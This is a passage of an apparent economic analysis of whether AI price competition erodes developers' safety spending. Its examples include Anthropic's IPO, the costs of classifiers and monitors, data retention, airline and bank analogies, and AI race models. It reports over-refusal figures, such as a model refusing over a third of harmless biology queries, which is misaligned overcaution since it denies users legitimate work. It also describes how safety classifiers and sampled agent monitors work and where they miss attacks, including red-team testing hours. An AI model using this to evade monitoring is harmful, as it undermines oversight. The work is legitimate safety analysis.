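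Like Anthropic in its listing, OpenAI accepted a discount in its private fundraising. The Daily Upside, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and was then close to a deal at $1.2 trillion. In November it raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics. The two discounts came within weeks of each other even though the companies' finances are very different, which suggests that market-wide sentiment mattered as much as either company's margins.

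### What regular reporting changes

As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish accounts regularly, and most American companies do so every quarter. Armina Rosenberg, a portfolio manager at Minotaur Capital, told Reuters that Anthropic's reports would be among the clearest tests of whether the economics of AI hold up. A bad quarter will now move the share price within minutes. Anthropic has told investors that it must continually release new models to stay competitive, so holding back a release for safety could reduce its revenue a quarter or two later.

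If Anthropic's accounts keep their present form, they will not show safety spending separately. The company could halve its safety budget, and investors would see only slightly lower research costs and slightly higher profit. This gives a manager under pressure a reason to cut safety spending, but it also makes the budget hard for impatient shareholders to attack. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measures of computing use, which would make a large cut easier to spot, though the company decides what counts as safety.

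Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell, but they can't replace the management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. In June, PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data to investors, had listed founder control and the trust's status as questions that the prospectus would settle.

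*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving public shareholders "zero voice" in how it is run. This is mostly an advantage for safety budgets, but it protects whatever the founders decide, and they could decide to spend less. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety one.

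On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back early training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve safety and security. The shares rose about 8% that day from the previous close. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), an automated market note, classes the delay as neutral news and lists revenue growth, a recovery in AI shares and likely inclusion in a stock index as the positives. Investors did not rush to punish the delay, though one day's trading can't show that they approve of caution.

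### Whether safety spending has followed revenue

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%.

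OpenAI's revenue and funding were both growing fast over those ten months, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation. Chips were scarce, and the safety team had to compete for them with products and the next model. More revenue can make that competition worse, because serving more customers takes more chips. The case is evidence that a richer developer doesn't automatically spend more on safety.

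Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 also fit badly with a simple link between revenue and safety spending. Although it had just reported an operating loss and rivals were cutting prices, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and in November it began moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its staff, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said the company was raising its standards and was not responding to an incident. The $117.6 billion that had arrived ten days earlier is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay over security in its October prospectus, before it had sold a share to the public, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But with reserves that large, its decisions cannot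 show how a developer behaves when money is short.

No documented case shows a frontier developer's safety spending following its revenue. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because developers do not publish annual safety spending, so nobody can compare it with revenue. A real test would require a developer that depends on investors, misses its revenue target and discloses its safety spending before and after the miss. OpenAI meets the first two conditions but has not said what it spends on safety. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the German investor page.

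## How the cost of safety measures weighs on a thin margin

Whether a developer short of money would drop a safety measure depends on how that measure costs money. Some measures are fixed costs, such as alignment research (which aims to make models behave as their developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and security against model theft. Others, such as classifiers (small models that block dangerous requests and answers), add to the cost of every query. Testing before release delays revenue from the new model. Some measures also reduce sales, because the developer turns customers away, withholds features or sets conditions that buyers dislike.

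### Fixed costs and costs per query

The developer in the earlier worked example sells 100 units at $10 each and pays $4 to serve each one, for a gross profit of $600. If it spends $40 on safety tests and adds a classifier that raises its serving cost by 10%, or another $40, each measure reduces that profit by about 7%.

| Case | Gross profit before safety costs | Safety tests | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
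| Starting point | $600 | $40 (7%) | $40 (7%) |
| Price halves | $100 | $40 (40%) | $40 (40%) |
| Price halves, volume rises sixfold | $600 | $40 (7%) | $240 (40%) |
| Price and serving cost halve, volume doubles | $600 | $40 (7%) | $40 (7%) |

When only the price falls, the tests and the classifier both take a much larger share of gross profit. If the lower price then attracts six times the usage, the tests return to 7% of gross profit, but the classifier must process six times as much text and still takes 40%. Its share falls only if the model becomes cheaper to serve and the classifier's cost falls at the same rate.

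Fixed safety costs take up a smaller share of revenue as a developer's revenue grows. If Anthropic's safety staff and computing cost the $1.7 billion a year estimated earlier, they would have taken up nearly three quarters of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 5% a year later.

The share of gross profit that a per-query safeguard takes can be written as a formula. If a developer charges a price p and its gross margin is m, each unit earns a gross profit of mp and costs (1 − m)p to serve. A safeguard that raises the serving cost by a fraction h therefore costs h(1 − m)p per unit. Dividing that by the gross profit gives:

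Share of gross profit lost = h(1 − m) ÷ m

The formula assumes that the developer can't raise its price to cover the safeguard, which is realistic in a price war, and that customers use the model as much as before. The table applies the formula to three overheads. The highest, 23.7%, was measured for an early set of classifiers.

| Added serving cost | 85% gross margin | 60% gross margin | 20% gross margin |
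|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 4% | 16% | 95% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4% |

Even the most expensive safeguard in the table would have cost Anthropic little at its 85% gross margin, but it would have taken all of the gross profit at a margin of 19%. A safeguard that adds 1% is affordable at almost any margin a developer could survive on. The effect on costs per query therefore depends a lot on whether real safeguards add closer to 1% or 24%.

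### What classifiers and monitoring cost

The best measurements come from Anthropic, which sells the models it tested and has a reason to present its safeguards as practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that screen for help with chemical weapons. One checks the request and the other checks the answer as the model generates it. In automated tests, the classifiers raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to 95%. The researchers estimated the overhead at 23.7% by applying costs per token to a random sample of real conversations. They assumed an efficient implementation, so a developer with a less efficient one could easily pay more.

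An earlier prototype of the classifiers had resisted thousands of hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website and app. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, which made the classifier as large as the model it protected. Switching to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced the overhead, and better training data and looser thresholds reduced the refusals. After these changes, the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

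*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) compares four successive designs. Replacing the first design's pair of classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together made the system harder to break but raised its cost by half. The third design added a cheaper classifier that reads everything and passes only about a tenth of conversations to the better one. The final design does the first check with a probe, a simple calculation that costs almost nothing because it uses numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

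| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a full classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cheapest classifier design was also the hardest to break, so at least in this case the developer did not have to choose between safety and cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% overhead and refuses harmless queries at a rate 87% lower than the original system. The 87% figure is generous because it starts from the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported, while the newer paper's test of the older design found only 0.073%. The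 final design also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The 1% figure applies to Claude Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's larger models. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the full classifier, which doesn't get cheaper when it protects a smaller model. On a model that costs a fifth as much to serve, the overhead would be about 5%. At a 20% gross margin, that would take a fifth of the gross profit. A developer that competes with cheap rivals by offering small models would therefore find the same safeguard harder to afford.

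The savings can also be large enough to pay for the research behind them. If classifiers had covered all of Anthropic's paid traffic in the first half of 2026, an overhead of 23.7% would have cost roughly $560 million and an overhead of 1% about $24 million. The newer paper has 29 authors. Even if all of them had worked on it full-time for a year, at $1 million each, Anthropic would have recovered the $29 million in about ten days. A developer that spends $100 million a year on serving would save less than $23 million a year from the same work, so it would need more than a year to recover the cost. It could copy the published method instead, though Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security reasons.

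Figures for monitoring AI agents are harder to find, but the same arithmetic should roughly hold. The overhead is the share of the agent's work that the monitor reads, multiplied by the monitor's cost relative to the agent's. A monitor that costs a fifth as much as the agent and reads everything adds 20%. If it reads only one step in twenty, it adds 1%, but it can miss whatever happens in the other nineteen. Anthropic has reported that reusing the main model's computation to spot dangerous requests can add as little work as one of the model's many layers. Its researchers tested this on harmful requests, whereas a monitor for agents must judge long chains of actions, which is harder.

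### The price of time

Outside testing costs little compared with what it protects. Sharma and colleagues paid testers $95,000, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, or about 26 hours each. For a developer losing $600 million of revenue a quarter to price cuts, the savings from cancelling a programme like that would be negligible.

Calendar time is harder to reduce. Having many people attack a model at once shortens testing, but some flaws take one person a long time to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that only one attack fully defeated the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, and that the person who found it spent 100 hours doing so. Testing that gave each person one working week would probably have missed it. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too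 quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. How much profit a developer gives up by waiting depends mostly on its lead time.

### When safety costs sales

A lost sale costs the developer the price minus what it saves by not serving the customer. Refusing a dollar of sales therefore costs 85 cents of gross profit at an 85% gross margin and 20 cents at a 20% margin. Either way, the loss is the same share of gross profit, so a classifier that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic costs the developer about 0.05% of its gross profit. The cost of running the classifier, however, takes a much larger share of gross profit when margins are thin.

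That calculation assumes the developer can save the serving cost. If its chips are fully booked, as Anthropic's were in 2026, it can sell the freed capacity to someone else and loses almost nothing. If the freed chips would sit idle and it still has to pay for them, it loses nearly the full price. Turning customers away for safety reasons could become much more expensive if the capacity due from 2027 exceeds demand.

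Average refusal rates also hide large losses of business in specialist fields. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs for danger, measured how often three Claude models refused to assess a sequence. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biology laboratory that is refused more than a third of the time will probably take its work elsewhere. But Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 (76% against 83%), so it seems better training could prevent much of the loss.

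Developers can also reduce the business they lose to refusals. When Fable 5 blocks a high-risk request in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. The customer still gets an answer, and Anthropic may still earn revenue from it.

A developer that withholds a product for safety may also have other reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, citing the danger of misuse. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) shared that concern but thought Anthropic probably also lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone. If so, Anthropic gave up less revenue than it seemed to, because it could not have made many of the sales anyway.

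Enforcing terms of service can also reduce revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months, several times what price cuts cost the company in the third quarter. Cutting off all of these customers would be one of the most expensive safety measures available to Anthropic, and it has not given up most of this revenue. Some of these customers are probably rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, and blocking them protects Anthropic's business as much as anyone's safety.

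### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a clearer case of a company refusing a sale on principle. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had rejected a condition allowing the government to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, calling the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the company warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or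 demand extra contractual protections.

Whether Anthropic lost this business over safety depends on how safety is defined. Limits on autonomous weapons count under most definitions, since they aim to prevent harm from the developer's own models. Limits on surveillance are closer to civil liberties. In both cases the company lost business because it would not remove a restriction, and falling prices played no part. The government's response also went well beyond taking its business elsewhere, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would react. Anthropic's total sales still grew fourteenfold in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and most of that growth came after the dispute became public.

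### Fable's data-retention rule

The best-documented case of a safety rule putting off ordinary customers began in June 2026. Many businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and the model's answers immediately. For Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, Anthropic began keeping that text for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes the rule as part of its safety work. Some attacks show up only as a pattern across many requests, so a company that deletes every request immediately cannot detect them.

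Safety seems to have been the real reason for the retention rule. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained text. In an August risk report, it wrote that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI publicly reaffirmed zero retention for approved business customers using its most capable models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, refused to test it because doing so would have exposed the benchmark's private questions. Nobody has published the revenue lost. Mowshowitz lists the retention problem among several explanations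 for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with users' dislike of some Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic backed down in September, less than three months after the rule took effect, and announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the 30 days of text on their own cloud services. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. The first version arrived in late November. Software occasionally scans the stored text and alerts the customer and Anthropic when it finds a possible attack. Anthropic cannot read the text behind the alert, and the customer decides how to respond. This protects a law firm whose account a hacker has taken over, but it is less effective when the customer is the attacker.

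Anthropic's replacement for its data retention policy cost it far less than permanently losing business customers would have. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company spent hundreds of hours designing the system with customers and will not charge for it. Anthropic can spread that development cost over all its customers, which would have been harder for a smaller developer.

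Anthropic changed a safety rule within weeks of a rival offering the same buyers better terms. Thin margins did not cause this retreat, since Anthropic's gross margin was still high shortly before it. High margins meant it could keep the rule and accept the lost sales, but it chose to look for a cheaper way to watch for attacks.

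## What other industries show about thin margins and safety

Frontier developers have sold AI on a large scale for only a few years, and none has gone through a long period of shrinking margins while publishing its accounts. Other industries have much longer records, and economists have studied what happened to safety at airlines, banks, hospitals and ordinary workplaces when profits fell, money ran short or competition grew. The results differ by industry.

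### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents the next, counting events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. The one-year gap matters because an accident can itself lower profit in the year it happens. She also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general improvements in aviation over time.

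An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise even though the data cover roughly a thousand accidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% fewer accidents to very slightly more. The effect was larger and statistically stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so the link is unlikely to exist only because some managers are better at both profit and safety.

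Smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Among those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents, depending on the method. The six largest, including American, Delta and United, showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish whether the groups differ, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are more common and create a hazard but do no serious harm. From 1981 to 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines, reported incidents rose with profit, which could be because more careful airlines report more of their own incidents.

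Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that federal inspectors may hold them to a stricter standard. Her data can't separate the two explanations, and the difference matters a lot for AI.

Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose blames their small samples, but her own result became inconclusive when she split the data into shorter periods. In a later study described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, so airlines close to their goals were the riskiest.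 One reading is that a manager who can still hit the target has a reason to cut maintenance, while a manager who has missed it badly does not. Madsen doubts that anyone makes this trade consciously. Rose's method could not have found this pattern because it assumes that risk moves steadily in one direction as margins change.

Neither study tests price competition itself. The United States let airlines compete on fares in 1978, and accident data in a separate survey by Rose show no rise in risk after that year, despite public worry about safety. A bad financial year may make accidents more likely at an individual airline, but price regulation was evidently not what kept the industry as a whole safe.

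### Banks

When a bank fails, its owners can lose no more than they put in, and much of the loss falls on other people. Deposit insurance repays the savers, so they have little reason to check how carefully the bank lends.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why deposit insurance had worked well for most of fifty years and then run into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, meaning the future profits that a licence to operate brings, and that banks with less to lose then made riskier loans and held less capital. According to a working-paper version, the data covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. The results supported his hypothesis, as reforms that increased competition were associated with lower charter values and more bank failures.

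Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the idea into a formal model. A bank can lend prudently or gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return overall, but it can still be the better choice for the bank, which earns more if it succeeds and leaves depositors or their insurer with the loss if it fails. A regulator closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors. The bank stays prudent as long as:

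Extra profit from gambling this year ≤ chance that the gamble fails × value of future profits

Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year from prudent lending and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are then worth $90 million. A gamble would add $4 million to this year's expected profit but has a 10% chance of closing the bank. The expected loss of future profits is $9 million, so the bank lends prudently. If competition cuts its yearly profit to $3 million, its future profits are worth only $27 million and the expected loss falls to $2.7 million, so the bank gambles. In the full model, the incentive to gamble also grows as banks bid up deposit rates, because a bank that fails doesn't have to pay the higher rates it promised.

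Regulators usually respond by making bank owners put in more of their own money. Owners with more at stake are more careful, but Hellmann and colleagues show that because capital is expensive, the rule also lowers the future profits that gave the bank a reason to be careful. They propose combining capital rules with a ceiling on deposit rates, which limits price competition directly. They present no data of their own, and their real-world examples are hard to interpret. In East Asia, for instance, governments let in more competitors while also lifting restrictions on risky lending and neglecting supervision, any of which could have led to a crisis.

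Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence that competition makes banks riskier "mixed" and argued that the theory left out borrowers. In their account, a bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and businesses have to take bigger risks to pay the higher interest. More of them then default, which makes the bank less safe.

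Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested the two theories on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were more likely to fail. However, a market with few banks can still be very competitive, and a single year of American data cannot show what happens to a bank as competition increases. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, studied changes in competition that individual banks had not caused. They found that more competition reduced banks' profits and charter values and "materially boosts bank risk". Their study is closer to the question about AI developers, which is what a company does as its rents shrink.

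The banking literature doesn't settle whether competition makes banks more or less stable. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little overall connection between competition and stability. The estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined each.

### Injuries at work and deaths in hospital

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines injuries among American companies' own workers. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected drops in its cash flow, and fell after unexpected gains. Cohn and Wardlaw used several methods to test whether these relationships were causal. A company's market value also dropped substantially as its injury rate rose. This suggests that many of these companies, because they were short of cash, skimped on safety measures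 that would have paid for themselves.

England's health service has tried two kinds of competition between hospitals. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with public purchasers, partly on price. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) found that more competition was associated with slightly higher death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals' death rates were not public until 1999. In later work on the same period, Propper and other colleagues found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, which purchasers could see, while their death rates rose.

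In 2006 the government in England let patients choose their hospital and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals had to attract patients through better care instead of lower prices. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals with many and few nearby rivals, before and after the change. Death rates fell more where competition was stronger, at no extra cost. A 10% fall in a standard index of market concentration was associated with a fall of about 3% in deaths after heart attacks.

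### Why the results differ

| Case | Could buyers see safety? | Who bore most of the loss? | Could the organisation raise money? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small airlines, lower profit | Crashes, but not maintenance | Passengers, the airline and its insurers | With more difficulty | More accidents |
| Large airlines, lower profit | Crashes, but not maintenance | Passengers, the airline and its insurers | More easily | No clear effect |
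| Banks, more competition | Savers had little reason to look | Savers' insurer | Varied | Disputed |
| Companies short of cash | Workers could see some of it | Workers, and owners through a lower share price | With difficulty | More injuries |
| Hospitals competing partly on price | No | Patients | Public funding | Slightly more deaths |
| Hospitals competing at fixed prices | Partly | Patients | Public funding | Fewer deaths |

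The hospital results suggest that competition improves the aspects of quality that buyers can see and compare. If price is negotiable, competition can damage the other aspects, because sellers can cut spending on them to lower their prices. Airlines partly avoid this problem because crashes are public and inspectors check the maintenance that passengers can't.

Making a company bear the cost of accidents is not enough to keep it safe. The companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study lost market value when workers were injured, yet they still let injuries rise when cash was short. A company with plenty of cash may also take risks if someone else would pay for the failure, as the bankers do in Hellmann and colleagues' model.

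Being close to failure could lead a company to take more risks or fewer. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* models how thin margins can make bankers more prudent, because a bad loan is more likely to make their bank fail. This resembles Madsen's finding that airlines far below their targets were safer. In the model, though, thinner margins still make banks more likely to fail overall, because the extra caution only partly makes up for the smaller cushion against losses.

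### What carries over to AI

AI customers are in a similar position to the purchasers of English hospital care in the 1990s. They notice quickly when a model writes bad code or invents a legal case, so competition should make models more reliable. But they can't see a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. Customers would probably see no difference between them even after ten years, because the first would have a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 99% chance.

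Businesses might not pay for the safer model even if they could tell which one it was. Airline passengers protect themselves by picking a careful airline, but a business that picks a careful AI developer mostly protects strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some safety measures also burden the buyer, as Anthropic found when customers objected to its 30-day data retention rule.

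This weakens the case for protecting developers' prices as a safety measure. The 2006 hospital reform worked because patients wanted better care, and better care is safer. If AI developers stopped competing on price, they would compete harder on capability, which is what customers can see. Higher prices would give developers more money, but not a reason to spend it on safety.

The banking theory is the best support for the squeeze view. Like a bank's owners, a developer's owners keep the gains from taking risks while outsiders may bear much of the harm, and the owners stand to lose the company's future profits. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. At the $1.7 billion a year estimated earlier, its safety work pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would destroy the company by about 0.11 percentage points. If a price war halved the company's value,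 the work would have to lower that chance by 0.23 points. Owners would still have a strong reason to pay for it, but a weaker one than before.

The owners' calculation covers only accidents that would put the company out of business, and it leaves out any harm beyond what the company is worth. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a regulator always closes a bank whose gamble fails. No regulator does the same to AI developers, and investigators may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model, especially one that thousands of people have downloaded. Boyd and de Nicoló's counterargument applies less well to AI because it depends on borrowers taking bigger risks to pay their interest, and a customer who pays more for AI has no obvious reason to become reckless.

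The airline evidence is harder to apply because nobody knows why large airlines were less affected. If it was because they could raise money, then Anthropic, with its large reserves, resembles a large airline, and a developer that needs new investment every year resembles a small one. But if federal inspectors made the difference, no AI developer resembles a large airline, since no agency inspects AI models as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft. For listed companies, which report results against investors' expectations every quarter, Madsen's results suggest that safety may be at greater risk when a developer is just short of its target than when it has clearly missed it.

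Rose's estimate for airlines can't be applied directly to AI developers. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell by four points in the third quarter of 2026, which on her estimate would mean about 4% more accidents. But its unadjusted margin had risen by about 180 points over the year to mid-2026, a far larger change than any airline sees in normal business. No one knows what would count as an accident for an AI developer, either. An airline's accidents happen on its own flights, whereas harm from a model may come months later, through a customer.

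The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, used the airline evidence in discussing competitive pressure and noted that direct studies of AI were lacking. They still appear to be lacking in late 2026. Anthropic now publishes its margins, but no developer publishes its yearly safety spending, and there are too few frontier developers for a comparison like Rose's, which covered 35 airlines over 30 years. Researchers could start by collecting reports of near misses, which are more common than disasters. Reporting would have to be compulsory and use the same definitions at every company, because otherwise a developer that cut its monitoring would find fewer problems and look safer.

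## What models of competition predict about profit, lead and caution

Without such data, researchers have used formal models to work out what profit-seeking companies would do under stated assumptions. Falling prices affect a race in several ways at once, and a model lets researchers change one effect at a time. These models can't measure how careful real developers are.

### Prize and lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is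 its "enmity" towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

Leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.8, which means a 20% chance. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution.

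If the leader with the small lead chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team would overtake it. At 0.3, for example, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Staying behind would give it only 0.15, because it would have a 30% chance of a rival's success, which is worth 0.5 to it. When the leader chooses 0.2, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.1 to the second team, so it has no reason to lower its safety.

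For companies, e can stand for the share of the winner's value that a company misses by coming second. If the winner is worth $100 billion and the runner-up $50 billion, e is 0.5. In the formula, cheap rivals make the leader more careful by shrinking the winner's premium, which lowers e, but they also make it less careful by shrinking its lead. The table applies the formula to several price-war scenarios.

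| Case | Winner's value | Runner-up's value | e | Lead | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $50 billion | 0.50 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Both values halve | $50 billion | $25 billion | 0.50 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Winner's premium halves | $75 billion | $50 billion | 0.33 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Lead halves | $100 billion | $50 billion | 0.50 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Premium and lead both halve | $75 billion | $50 billion | 0.33 | 0.1 | 30% |
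| Runner-up's value halves | $100 billion | $25 billion | 0.75 | 0.2 | 27% |

A fall in profits that reduces every developer's profits in proportion does not change their incentive to be cautious. If profits halve, winning is worth half as much, but a disaster also destroys half as much. In the banking model of Hellmann and colleagues, by contrast, the gain from gambling stayed the same when profits fell. A price war that cuts the runner-up's profits more than the leader's makes the race worse, even though the industry earns less.

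Adding teams raises the danger because it narrows the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chances would be 50% and 80%. They are lower because no team can see that a rival is close behind.

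A team in this model never runs out of money, and safety only slows it down. The model therefore leaves out the squeeze view's central claim, that developers with thin margins can't pay for safety. It does include the restraint view's claim about the size of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same framework to study sharing the winner's prize, which would lower e much as cheap rivals do.

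### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its budget on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This supports the squeeze view to the extent that cheap AI models bring more serious contenders into the race.

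In their model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, yet firms race anyway. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

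Suppose AGI would earn the winner $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. A firm that builds AGI therefore expects to lose $20 billion. If two firms are racing, one that drops out still expects to lose $90 billion when its rival succeeds. If it stays, it has an even chance of winning, and its expected loss falls to $55 billion. So it stays, although both firms would be better off if neither had started.

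Giving each firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on precautions. When there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. Falling margins leave firms with less money, so AGI should arrive later in either case. It would be more dangerous if there were few firms, as the squeeze view predicts, and safer if there were many, as the restraint view predicts.

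Whether the AI industry is above the critical number depends on how likely and how costly the firms expect a catastrophe to be. Executives who warn of extinction while building more capable systems behave like firms above that number, but they would behave the same way if they privately thought the danger was small. Their conduct therefore doesn't show which is the case. Dziuda's suggested policy of having fewer competitors and supporting each one more would suit the largest developers.

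### When two firms can slow down together

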